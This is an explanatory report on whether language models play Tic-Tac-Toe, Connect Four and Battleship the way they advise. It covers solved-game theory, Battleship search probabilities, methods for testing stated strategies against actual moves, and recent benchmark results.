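# Do language models play board games the way they say the games should be played?

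## What are the three games, and what would a correct strategy say?

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain how to play a simple board game well, but they do not always play the way they explain. A model might sensibly advise a user to take the centre in Tic-Tac-Toe and to block whenever the opponent has two in a row. When the user then starts a game and gets two in a row, the model may put its mark somewhere else. Researchers have looked for this mismatch in Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Battleship. These games are suitable because people already know, or can compute, what good play is.

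In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024) ran 2,310 games of Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Gomoku (five in a row on a larger board) among seven language models and a random player. Their prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, told players that they must block their opponent's alignments to avoid defeat. The researchers then counted missed blocks. A model that missed one had been given the rule, although it had not come up with the rule itself.

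A model's stated strategy is what it recommends, whether as general advice, a list of rules, a plan or a program, and its actual play is the moves it makes when it must choose. The strategy can be right or wrong, the play can be good or bad, and the play may or may not follow the strategy, whatever the quality of either. A model that recommends answering a corner opening in Tic-Tac-Toe with another corner, and then does so, follows its own advice but loses to a good opponent. A model that recommends opening in the centre but opens in a corner ignores its own advice without hurting its result, since both openings lead to a draw against perfect play. The missed block is worse than either case because the advice was right and following it would have prevented the mistake.

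A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls the draw by making the probability of a token with score z proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the token for the blocking square scores one point more than the token for a useless square. The model is then about 2.7 times as likely to write the block as the useless move at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, so does the probability of the useless move. The same model can therefore block in one run and not in the next, so one lost game proves little. Topsakal and colleagues left the temperature at its default and repeated each match-up only five times.

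Advice and moves also tend to come from separate prompts. Unless the prompt for the move includes the advice, any agreement between the two must come from what the model learned in training.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person can know that one should block and still play badly, because blocking requires noticing which line on the board needs it this turn. Ryle also argued that know-how cannot simply be a stock of rules that people consult before they act. Applying a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, and if doing it well required a further rule, applying that rule would require another, and so on without end. Some philosophers reject this argument and hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. A tester doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on either view a person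 can state a rule correctly and still misapply it.

### Tic-Tac-Toe

Two players, X and O, take turns marking an empty square in a three-by-three grid, and X goes first. The first to fill a row, column or diagonal with their own marks wins. A full grid with no such line is a draw. The numbers 1 to 9 can stand for the squares, left to right and top to bottom, so that 5 is the centre, 1, 3, 7 and 9 are the corners, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 are the sides.

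The truth about a position comes from a procedure called minimax. Give every finished game a value: +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, 0 for a draw. Then work backwards. A position with X to move has the highest value among the positions X can reach from it, and a position with O to move has the lowest, because each side picks what suits it best. The sample position in the Tic-Tac-Toe prompt of Topsakal and colleagues makes a good worked case:

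```
X X .
. O .
. X O
```

It is O's turn, and squares 3, 4, 6 and 7 are empty. If O marks 4, 6 or 7, X completes the top row at 3, so each of those moves has the value +1. If O marks 3, X cannot win at once and has three replies to consider:

- X marks 4, and O completes a line at either 6 or 7.
- X marks 6, and O completes the diagonal 3-5-7.
- X marks 7, and O completes the right-hand column at 6.

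All three end at −1, so the best X can get is −1. O's four moves are worth −1, +1, +1 and +1, so O chooses the −1. Square 3 is the only optimal move, meaning the only one that keeps the best result O can force. It blocks X and creates two threats at once, so O wins, while any other move loses a won game.

Minimax gives the empty board a value of 0, a draw. The computation is small because there are only 765 positions when rotations and reflections count as the same. Every opening move also has a value of 0. O can hold the draw against a centre opening by taking a corner, and against a corner or side opening by taking the centre, so no opening wins by force. No opening loses by force either, because an extra mark never hurts its owner. If O could force a win after X opened on square 2, for example, then the first player could force a win from an empty board, where the opponent has no extra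 mark. O's drawing replies show that the first player can't.

Wrong replies do lose, however. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (Pan, 2022) works through the case where O answers a centre opening on a side, such as square 2. X takes corner 1 and threatens 9, so O must block there. X then takes 4, which threatens both 6 and 7. Players call this double threat a fork, and X wins because O can block only one of the two squares.

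Writers disagree about which opening to recommend in tic-tac-toe. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* ranks the corner highest, because only one of O's eight replies, the centre, is safe. Pan prefers the centre, which lies on four winning lines, compared with three for a corner and two for a side, though half of O's replies to it are safe. They disagree about how best to exploit a weak opponent. Minimax ranks the openings equal, so a tester who marks a model down for recommending either one is not measuring optimal play.

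Pan also remarks that minimax is not practical for a person at the table, and people use rules instead. The best-known list goes back to a program of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon from 1972. Kevin Crowley and Robert Siegler took it up to study how children play. The player goes down the list and makes the first move that applies:

1. Win: complete a line that already holds two of your marks.
2. Block: stop the opponent from doing so.
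3. Fork: create two threats at once.
4. Block a fork: prevent the opponent from creating one.
5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side.

The order of the rules matters, because a player who put "block" above "win" would pass up winning moves. Rule 4 is also harder to apply than it looks. Suppose X holds the opposite corners 1 and 9, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. X could fork at 3 or at 7. O has to take a side, say 2, which forces X to answer at 8, where there is no fork. Occupying 3 or 7 is the natural reading of the rule, but it loses. If O takes 3, O threatens 7, and X's block at 7 gives X two threats of its own, at 4 and 8. In minimax terms the corners are worth +1 and the sides 0, so O, the minimizing player, takes a side. The list is therefore perfect only if "block a fork" means making a threat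 that forces the opponent to reply somewhere harmless, or occupying the forking square when that is safe.

Published lists can get this kind of detail wrong. In *Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy*, Rapaport (2002) reproduces one from an encyclopedia of computer science: win, block, fork, occupy the opponent's forking square, take a corner, take anything. It has no rule for taking the centre, though a reader skimming it would probably think it was correct. The heading assigns the list to X, who usually moves first and can manage without a centre rule by starting in a corner. A second player using the same list would answer a corner opening with another corner. If X starts at 1 and O takes 9, X goes to 3, O must block at 2, and X goes to 7, threatening to win at both 4 and 5.

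Children show something like the gap between knowing that and knowing how. Crowley and Siegler (1993), in *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe*, found that children's strategies are rule-based and that they add new rules one at a time. Siegler and Crowley, in *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, describe a related experiment in which nine-year-olds who did not yet use forks judged forking to be smarter than their own approach of winning and blocking. The parallel with a model that volunteers a rule and then breaks it is loose, because the children were judging a strategy somebody else displayed, which is easier than producing the advice unprompted.

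Many tests of language models use a random opponent, one that picks uniformly among the legal moves. In tic-tac-toe, even a player who also moves at random often beats this opponent. *TICTACTOEPROBLEM*, a notebook hosted at Williams College, covers all 362,880 orders in which two random players can fill the nine squares. The first player wins 58.5% of the games, the second player wins 28.8%, and 12.7% are draws.

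One can get the same figures by hand by assuming that the players fill the whole board and ignore wins until the end. There are 126 ways to divide the squares, five for X and four for O. In 62 of them only X has a line, in 12 only O has one, in 16 nobody does, and in 36 both do. In those 36, the winner is whoever finished a line first. According to the site djm.cc, which sets out this count, that is O in 1,944 of the 2,880 possible orders, which leaves 936 for X. X's probability of winning is therefore (62 + 36 × 936/2880) / 126 = 737/1260. The 16 patterns without a line give a draw probability of 16/126 = 8/63, which is the answer in the US National Security Agency's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018).

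A careful first player nearly always beats a random opponent. Say X opens at corner 1. Seven of O's eight replies let X force a win. One time in eight, O plays the centre, and X takes 9. To avoid losing, O must then choose a side square (4 chances in 6), find the one blocking square among four (1 in 4), and find the next among two (1 in 2). O's chance of a draw is therefore 1/8 × 4/6 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/96. So a first player's win rate against a random opponent runs from 58.5% for no skill to about 99% for good play, and a model that wins 60% of such games has shown almost no skill. A random player that can make illegal moves is even easier to beat. In the tournament run by Topsakal and colleagues, the random player was sometimes disqualified for invalid moves.

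### Connect Four

Connect Four uses an upright board with 7 columns and 6 rows. Players take turns dropping a disc into a column, where it falls to the lowest free square, and White moves first. The first player to get four discs in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and the game is a draw if the board fills up first. The usual notation labels the columns a to g and the rows 1 to 6 from the bottom, so d1 is the bottom square of the middle column.

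James Allen announced a solution to Connect Four on 1 October 1988, and Victor Allis announced his own, found independently, 15 days later (Tromp, *John's Connect Four Playground*). *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four* (Allis, 1988) proved that White can always win, but only by starting in the middle column. Allis's program, VICTOR, combined nine strategic rules, each with a proof, with a large search for the positions that the rules could not settle. Both solutions were "weak", meaning that they establish the value of the starting position and a way to achieve it. A "strong" solution gives the value of every position that can arise. Tromp produced a strong solution by using about 40,000 hours of computer time to build a database of all positions after eight moves, from which a program can work out the value of any later position in seconds.

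Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, has since produced a complete look-up table in 47 hours on a single processor core. It takes up 89.6 gigabytes and covers about 4.5 trillion positions. The table puts one opening as a win for the first player, two as draws and four as losses, arranged symmetrically:

| Opening column | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
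| Result for the first player under perfect play | loss | loss | draw | win | draw | loss | loss |

Connect Four is a sharper test than Tic-Tac-Toe, where advice about the first move hardly matters. In Connect Four, only one of the seven opening columns keeps the win for the first player, and four of the others let the opponent force a win.

The win is also slow. Böck confirms that against the longest resistance it comes on the 41st disc, with one square left on the board. Along the way, White often has only one winning move. Allis found that after 1. d1 d2, White must play d3, because any other move lets Black at least draw. After 1. d1 c1, Allis told the program to try c2 first, the natural-looking move on top of Black's disc. A long search showed that c2 loses the win and that f1, which VICTOR had suggested, keeps it. Before the result was known, two expert players had felt that Black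 could at least draw the game.

Good general advice covers much less of Connect Four than of Tic-Tac-Toe. "Play in the centre, build threats, block" is sound, but it gives no reason to prefer f1 to c2. The program VICTOR relied on a database of about half a million positions to play White perfectly in real time.

Some versions of the game do have a short and complete strategy. For boards with an even number of rows and at most six columns, Allis gives two rules by which Black never loses. On a six-column board:

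- In columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, always answer White in the same column.
- In columns 3 and 4, answer White's first disc in the other of the two columns. After that, answer in the same column while there is room, and in the other one when there is not.

The proof is short. Black gets every even-numbered row in the outer columns. Any diagonal four passes through two outer columns at heights of opposite parity, so Black holds one of its squares. Any horizontal four spans both middle columns and at least two outer ones, and Black holds the outer squares in even rows and at least one middle square in odd rows. White never gets a vertical four because Black keeps replying in the same column. If a model's advice consisted of these two rules, anyone could check it against every possible game. No strategy this short is known for White on the standard board.

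The correct strategy also depends on the board's dimensions, so memorised advice can fail on a board of another size. In Tromp's table of results, the standard board is a win for the first player, the board with one column fewer is a win for the second, and the 7 by 7 board, one row taller than the standard one, is a draw. Tromp also notes that on six-column boards where the first player can win, the winning opening is never in a central column. "Start in the middle", the most important fact about the standard game, is therefore bad advice on those boards. The 7 by 7 board has about 162 trillion positions by Böck's count, some 36 times as many as the standard board, and counting them alone took almost two days. Böck's look-up table does not cover this board, so a researcher who tests models on it needs a solver built for that size, meaning a program that returns the true value of each move.

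### Battleship

In Battleship, each player secretly places ships of various lengths horizontally or vertically on a grid, usually 10 by 10. The players then take turns firing at squares on each other's grids, and the opponent announces whether each shot hit or missed. The first player to hit every square of every enemy ship wins.

The layout is hidden, so the player has to work from the set of layouts that fit the answers so far, rather than use minimax over visible positions. *Constrained Optimal Querying* (2022) simplifies the game to a one-player problem in which the program picks a legal layout uniformly at random and the player tries to minimise the average number of shots. The optimal move is then the shot that minimises the expected number of shots still needed. This assumes that every layout is equally likely. The probabilities and the best shot would be different against a person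 who likes to hide ships along the edges.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a 5 by 5 grid with one ship of length 3. In each row the ship can start in column 1, 2 or 3, which makes 15 horizontal placements, and there are 15 vertical ones by the same count. Of these 30 placements, the following numbers cover each square:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
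| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A first shot has a 6/30 (20%) chance of hitting at the centre, a 2/30 (6.7%) chance at a corner, and a 12% chance at a random square.

Each answer changes the probabilities. If the centre shot misses, 24 placements remain. The squares directly beside the centre appear in 3 of them, so their chance falls from 16.7% to 12.5%, while the squares diagonal to the centre still appear in 4, so their chance rises from 13.3% to 16.7%. The player should therefore fire at a diagonal square next. If the centre shot hits, only 6 placements remain, each of the four neighbouring squares has a 1 in 3 chance, and the diagonal squares have none. A player who keeps firing diagonally after a hit is applying the rule for a miss. *Multi-answer Constrained Optimal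 Querying* (2024) maps the same kind of probabilities as a game goes on, and there too the chance of a hit gradually grows.

Most players know a simpler rule, the checkerboard search. The player colours the squares alternately black and white and fires at only one colour. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so any ship of length 2 or more must cover at least one square of the chosen colour. On a 10 by 10 board, this guarantees a hit on every ship within 50 shots, whereas careless firing can take up to 99 shots to hit a ship of length 2. The chosen squares form diagonals, which the player can space further apart when hunting longer ships. *How to survive the Squid Games using probability theory* (2024) describes a diagonal pattern that is certain to find a ship of length 5 within 12 turns on its board, and compares it with three other methods: firing at the same pattern with the most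 likely squares first, firing at the whole board with the most likely squares first, and firing at random.

These rules of thumb can conflict, even on the 5 by 5 grid. Every placement of the length-3 ship covers exactly one of the eight squares whose row and column numbers add up to 4, 7 or 10. Eight shots are therefore always enough to find the ship, compared with twelve for the smaller colour of the checkerboard. Firing at these squares in order of likelihood takes 3.9 shots on average, while random fire takes 6.5. The centre offers the best chance of an immediate hit, but it is not one of the eight squares, and a player who starts there cannot do as well. After a miss in the centre, no later shot can rule out more than four placements, and at most two shots can rule out that many. The search therefore takes at least nine shots in the worst case and at least 4.1 on average. Firing where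 a hit is most likely is good advice, but here it falls slightly short of the best search.

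## How can a stated strategy be turned into something testable?

A tester can check a strategy only where it picks out a move, as "take the centre" does for one decision in Tic-Tac-Toe and "stay flexible" never does. A model's answer can be more or less definite depending a good deal on the question, and testers can ask in at least six ways. The sample prompts below are for Tic-Tac-Toe, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 as before.

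| What the tester asks for | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| General advice | "What is the best strategy for Tic-Tac-Toe?" |
| Ordered rules | "Write a numbered list of rules for playing O. In each position I will use the first rule that applies." |
| A move in a given position | "X is on 1 and 9, O is on 5, and it is O's turn. Which square should O take?" |
| A complete plan | "You are X. Give your first move, then your reply to everything O could do, until the game ends." |
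| A program | "Write a Python function that takes a board and returns the square O should mark." |
| A forecast | "If both players play perfectly, how likely is X to win, and how likely is a draw?" |

Asking a model for general advice, as an ordinary user would, shows which ideas its answer includes without further prompting. Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, asked four GPT models for optimal strategies in this way. Such answers often leave out which rule comes first and how to choose between two moves that both fit the advice. For example, GPT-3.5 recommended building winning formations in Connect Four while blocking the opponent's, which leaves a player unsure what to do when one move can't do both.

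A numbered list puts the rules in order of priority, but a single rule can still allow more than one move. "Take a corner", for example, leaves a choice when two corners are free. The Newell and Simon list is also widely reproduced, and a model may be repeating it from memory, so a correct list is weak evidence that the model can recognize a fork on an actual board.

A model's recommended move for a single position needs no interpretation, because a solver can mark it right or wrong. But asking for one hardly differs from asking the model to play. During games, *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) uses a prompt that shows the board, lists the legal moves and tells the model to pick the best one. A tester who used the same wording to ask for "advice" would be measuring the model's play twice.

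The idea of asking for a complete plan comes from experimental economics. In the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in the 1960s, participants state in advance what they would do at every possible decision point, and the experimenter then plays the game out for them. This reveals choices in situations that real play would seldom reach. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) similarly defines a complete strategy as one that assigns a move to every board state in which it is the player's turn, and a partial strategy as one that does so for only some of them.

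A complete plan for X in Tic-Tac-Toe is long but feasible to write out. It needs an opening move, a reply to each of O's 8 possible first moves, a reply to each of the 8 × 6 sequences possible after O's second move, and a reply to each of the 8 × 6 × 4 possible after O's third. X's last move is forced, so the plan has at most 249 entries. A wrong entry may be a clerical slip rather than a strategic mistake. Connect Four has 4.5 trillion positions, too many for anyone to write the plan out as a list.

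A strategy written as a program returns a move in every position, so the tester has nothing left to interpret. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had three language models write complete strategies for both seats of 20 computer-generated betting games, and the game engine played the programs as written. However, a program can fail for reasons that have little to do with strategy, such as a bug in the code that looks for forks. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submit a strategy in words together with the program meant to carry it out, so a reader can compare the two. The study's scheme for labelling submissions includes a category, "feint", for code that seems designed to mislead the opponent, perhaps through comments that do not match the logic.

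### Does a model's code play better than the model?

In the studies that have compared a model's direct moves with code written for the same game, the code usually does better, partly because researchers often add a search algorithm to it. Lehrach and colleagues (2025) argued in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* that asking a model for moves leads to frequent illegal moves and shallow play. They proposed that the model instead write the rules of the game as a program, and that a standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, choose the moves. The algorithm tries many continuations from the current position and favours the moves that turn out well.

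Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, ran this comparison on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four. Two small OpenAI models wrote the rules correctly at the first attempt. In 30 games per pairing, the code with search then played against a model choosing its moves directly:

| Game | Model that wrote the code | Wins for code with search | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
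| Tic-Tac-Toe | GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | GPT-5-nano | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Connect Four | GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Connect Four | GPT-5-nano | 30 | 0 | 0 |

These models could evidently state the rules well enough for a search algorithm to win using them. But the code they wrote contained no strategy, so the result is little evidence of whether they knew how to play well.

*AutoHarness* (2026) comes closer to testing a stated strategy, because the program itself chooses the moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for 16 one-player games that averaged a reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2, choosing moves directly, averaged 0.844 with a high reasoning setting and 0.635 without reasoning. This compares different models, and the programs went through up to 256 rounds of improvement, so they are a poor record of what Gemini would have advised at the outset. The experiment excluded two-player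 games because a good policy for them often has to search during play.

None of these comparisons has the same model write a program that chooses moves in Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four or Battleship, without added search or rounds of correction, and then play that game itself. That would be the cleanest way to compare a model's coded strategy with its actual play.

### What does a forecast reveal?

A forecast covers the whole game and doesn't specify any moves. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, collected forecasts for 121 two-player games, most of them new variants of Tic-Tac-Toe. In one variant, the second player may place two pieces on their first turn, and in another, a player who gets three in a row loses. About 20 people judged each game without playing it, and the researchers sampled each model 20 times per game.

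The researchers prompted forecasters to assume that both players play "reasonably" and to estimate two numbers: the chance p that the first player wins if the game is not drawn, and the chance d of a draw. They combined these into an expected payoff for the first player, (2p − 1)(1 − d), on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). A forecaster who answers 70% for p and 40% for d therefore expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

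For 78 of the games, the researchers had an estimate of the payoff under optimal play, which was always −1, 0 or +1. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 0.5 of that estimate.

| Forecaster | Accurate forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated games between random players | 57% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% | 0.42 |
| People | 69% | 0.32 |
| o1 | 72% | 0.35 |
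| o3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 0.15 |
| Simulated games between tree-search players | 91% | 0.06 |

GPT-4 did little better than someone who watched random games. Letting it write out its thoughts first did not help (59%), but the models trained to reason did much better. GPT-5 came close to the tree search. The tree search's score is somewhat inflated, because where the researchers could not derive the optimal payoff mathematically, they used the result on which 50 tree-search games agreed.

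It is possible to predict a game's result well without knowing which moves are good. For example, the argument in the previous section shows that the second player cannot force a win in Tic-Tac-Toe, but it doesn't show which moves are good. The models' reasoning traces suggest that they often estimate payoffs by comparing the game with a familiar one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made such comparisons in 83% of its payoff-estimation traces and played out moves in 44%. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 77% and 15%.

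The payoff formula can also give the same result for right and wrong beliefs about a game. Tic-Tac-Toe is always drawn under perfect play, so the correct payoff is 0, but a forecaster who expects no draws and an equal number of wins for each side also gets 0. A tester who wants to know whether a model understands Tic-Tac-Toe should therefore look at its answers about draws and wins separately. The word "reasonably" is ambiguous too, since a model may take it to mean perfect play or the play of sensible beginners. Collins and colleagues did not have the models play the games, so their study cannot show whether good forecasters are good players.

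### Following vague advice can lose

The position in the third sample prompt shows how much can depend on a few loose words. O has answered a corner opening in the centre, and X has taken the opposite corner:

```
X . .
. O .
. . X
```

GPT-4o told Carvalho and colleagues, among other things, that a player should take the centre and that corners are optimal when the centre is gone. When X holds corners 1 and 9 and O holds the centre, O has no line to complete and nothing to block, so following this advice means taking corner 3 or 7. Both lose, as the discussion of the fork rule showed, because X must block in the last corner and doing so creates two threats at once. Any side square draws. If O takes 2, X must block at 8, and every later move is also a forced block: O at 7, X at 3, O at 6 and X at 4, which fills the board.

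GPT-4's advice for X was to open in a corner, play the opposite corner if the opponent takes the centre, block, and look for a line of three. A player who follows this advice as X always beats a player who follows GPT-4o's advice as O. A model that lost this way would have followed its own advice, so the loss would be due to flawed advice.

A lenient reader could take GPT-4o's sentence about corners to cover only the case where the opponent has the centre. The advice would then name no move here, and the tester should leave the position out. Spelling the advice out as a list does not fix the problem, however. Cui and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with the list "win, block, centre, corner, side", which in their example draws against a centre opening and loses to a player who starts in a corner.

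If O follows the advice, an opponent who plays X at random would almost never expose the flaw. X opens in a corner with probability 4/9 and then takes the opposite corner with probability 1/7. After O takes a corner, X must block, with probability 1/5, and then take the winning square, with probability 1/3. The product is 4/945, so O loses this way in about 0.4% of games.

### How to score the advice

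The easiest way to grade advice is to score it against a rubric, for instance giving one point each for winning, blocking, forking and stopping forks. This works even when the advice is too vague to turn into moves, but it can reward advice just for using the right words. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) sorts models' justifications for their moves by keywords. It classes a justification containing "fork" or "winning move" as winning logic, and one containing "best move" as heuristic reasoning. These labels depend on wording, so a model that claims a fork where there is none gets the same label as one that has found a real fork.

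Graders also disagree, and the raw rate of agreement can mislead. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), two models coded 3,195 explanations that other models had given for their choices in repeated games. They agreed on 84.0% of the codes for whether the player considered how long the game would last, and on 86.6% of those for whether it modelled its opponent. Yet the study found the agreement on opponents to be the weaker of the two, after correcting for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

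kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both graders say "yes" to 90% of the texts. They would then agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 86.6% gives a kappa of only 0.26. If they instead say "yes" to half of the texts, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 84.0% gives a kappa of 0.68.

A stricter method is to translate the advice into a policy, a procedure that returns a move for each position, and check every move with a solver. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) uses solvers to score models' own moves in Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, and the same tools would work on advice. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) counts a Tic-Tac-Toe move as optimal if minimax could have chosen it, so a player isn't penalized for picking one of several equally good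 moves. For Connect Four, that study reports only win rates and game lengths, on the grounds that the game is too large for exact scoring to be easy. With a ready-made solver like the one in *SPIN-Bench*, a tester can score each Connect Four move exactly.

Translating the stated strategy into a policy is the weak point, because whoever writes the policy has to fill gaps in the advice. Say X holds the neighbouring sides 2 and 4, O holds the centre, and the advice for O is again "take a corner". Corners 1, 3 and 7 are safe. Corner 9 loses, because O then threatens to win at 1, and when X blocks there, X threatens to win at both 3 and 7. A translator who knows the game may choose a safe corner without noticing that the advice doesn't specify which corner to take. It is fairest to report results for both the most and the least favourable readings of the advice.

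The solver should also examine every position the policy can reach, because random games can miss situations that matter in competent play. Aguilar Martín showed this with programs that state the rules of a small chess variant. In this variant, if a game reaches 100 moves, counting both sides, the side with more pieces wins. That rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A check against 40 random games therefore misses the rule with probability (1 − 0.025)^40, or about 36%. A player whose program lacked the rule scored 40.4% against a player with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match. Random games are even less likely to reveal the flaw in "take a corner", for the same reason.

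One way to test a stated strategy is to give it to another player and see whether they play better. Cui and colleagues did this with 100 chess puzzles. A chess engine supplied the strategy, a language model put it into words, and another player, often a second copy of the same model, used the description to play. The score was the estimated chance of winning from the final position. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.622 without help and 0.813 with a description that o3 had written from the engine's strategy. With only a list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", it scored 0.611, about the same as without help.

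The gain depends heavily on which model receives the advice. The same descriptions raised the weaker model gpt-oss-120b from 0.195 to 0.580, twice o3's gain. Cui and colleagues therefore treat the result as a measure of how useful a description is to a given kind of player. A strong player can repair bad advice, and a weak one can fail to use good advice. Shadarevian and colleagues found a similar dependence on the player when they showed players their opponent's program, which raised winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game. On five games that they could solve exactly, GPT-5.4 went from 81% of the way between the worst and the best response to essentially the best one, while the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 53%.

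The choice of opponent also matters. Cui and colleagues had 30 students play puzzles with descriptions from a chess book and with descriptions by o3. When the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply, the students did slightly better with o3's text (0.604 against 0.573). When the researchers instead considered three replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst, the students did slightly better with the book (0.531 against 0.513). These differences are small, but they fit a familiar weakness of written advice, which covers the expected line better than the alternatives.

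### An audit of a hundred decisions

Rule conformity measures whether the model follows its own advice, which none of these scores does. It is the share of moves that follow the stated strategy, counting only positions where the strategy names a move.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 decisions from one model's games, the model's advice specifies a move in 80. The tester excludes the other 20 because the advice doesn't cover them or is too vague. For each of the 80, the tester records whether the model played the advised move and uses a solver to determine whether that move was optimal.

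| | Advised move optimal | Advised move not optimal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model followed the advice | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Model ignored the advice | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The accuracy of the advice is 64/80, or 80%. Conformity is 60/80, or 75%. Some of that would arise by luck. If the advice names one move and there are four legal ones, a random player conforms 25% of the time, and if it allows two of the four, 50%. Suppose the average over the 80 positions is 25%. The same correction as in Cohen's kappa then gives

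(0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67,

so the model covers two thirds of the distance between random conformity and perfect conformity.

The 14 decisions in which the model ignored correct advice may show a knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right rule and then acts against it. They are not necessarily all mistakes, because a position can have several optimal moves. The 10 decisions in which the model followed bad advice are failures of the opposite-corners kind. The table shows only that the model made between 50 and 70 optimal moves in the 80 positions. The exact number depends on which moves it made when it ignored the advice.

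Random play is also a lenient baseline. Any competent player blocks an open line, whether or not they advise it, so blocking raises conformity without showing that the advice and the moves are connected. Positions where the advice differs from good play are better evidence of a connection. In the audit, the model followed its advice in 78% of cases when the advice was right (50 of 64) and 63% when it was wrong (10 of 16). A strong player choosing moves without regard to the advice would have matched it much less often when it was wrong. Opening moves in Tic-Tac-Toe are useful for the same reason. They are all equally good, so the strength of the move doesn't explain why a model that recommends the centre keeps opening there.

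### What it takes to show that advice predicts play

If stated strategy predicts playing strength, models that give better advice should also play better. Testing this requires comparing several models whose advice differs in quality. If every model recommends the same sound rules, their advice can't be used to predict which ones play better.

The tester therefore needs a comparison across models, games or positions. Comparing models is the obvious choice, but studies tend to include few of them. Carvalho and colleagues tested four, which can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a ranking by advice would exactly match a ranking by play one time in 24 by chance. More capable models also tend to be better at most things, so a match between advice and play across models may reflect general ability rather than anything specific to the game.

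Shadarevian and colleagues show how to account for general ability, although they predict play in some games from play in others, not from advice. They ranked ten models on 50 betting games and then on six new games, including a board game and a negotiation. The rankings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order. When they controlled for each model's score on LMArena, a general leaderboard, the correlation was still 0.90, but with only ten models, the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 1.00. A study of advice could use the same design, with a score for each model's advice in place of the first ranking. It could also avoid differences in general ability altogether by testing whether a single model plays better in the kinds of position for which its advice is better.

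Both tests must also use the same board and rules. Carvalho and colleagues' Connect Four program uses a 7 by 7 board by default, but most of the advice they collected describes the standard board, which has six rows. Perfect play leads to different results on the two boards.

A test needs more games to detect a smaller difference between players. *SPIN-Bench* plays ten games per pair of models in Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four. If a model's true win rate is 60%, the standard error after ten games is about 15 percentage points. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* plays 100 games per pairing, which lowers the standard error to about 5 points. To have an 80% chance of telling a 60% player from a 70% player at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 350 games from each. Scoring individual moves with a solver gets more information from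 each game, but moves from the same game are not independent, and 50 games with the same sequence of moves provide little more evidence than one.

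## How well do models play these games when they may reason before moving?

The four GPT models that Carvalho and colleagues asked for strategies predate most models trained to reason, which write out their reasoning at length (the reasoning trace) before choosing a move. A mismatch between good advice and poor play matters today only if current models still play poorly, and whether they do depends on the game. In recent tests, the best models made few or no mistakes in Tic-Tac-Toe and chose good shots in Battleship, but they lost at Connect Four to an imperfect search program. Stronger models have come out since.

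### Tic-Tac-Toe

Jakub Rada and Viliam Lisý ran the fullest recent test in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. Nine models played 100 games against each of three opponents, moving first in half of them. The opponents were a random player, a Monte Carlo tree search limited to 1,000 simulations, and minimax, which chose at random among equally good moves. The researchers requested high reasoning effort wherever the provider offers that setting. A game counted as failed if the model gave an illegal or unreadable move.

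| Model | Wins against random | Draws with tree search | Draws with minimax | Lost / failed against minimax | Optimal moves against minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89 | 75 | 76 | 22 / 2 | 88.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83 | 68 | 80 | 12 / 8 | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91 | 93 | 84 | 16 / 0 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 93 | 93 | 90 | 10 / 0 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92 | 90 | 91 | 9 / 0 | 95.6% |
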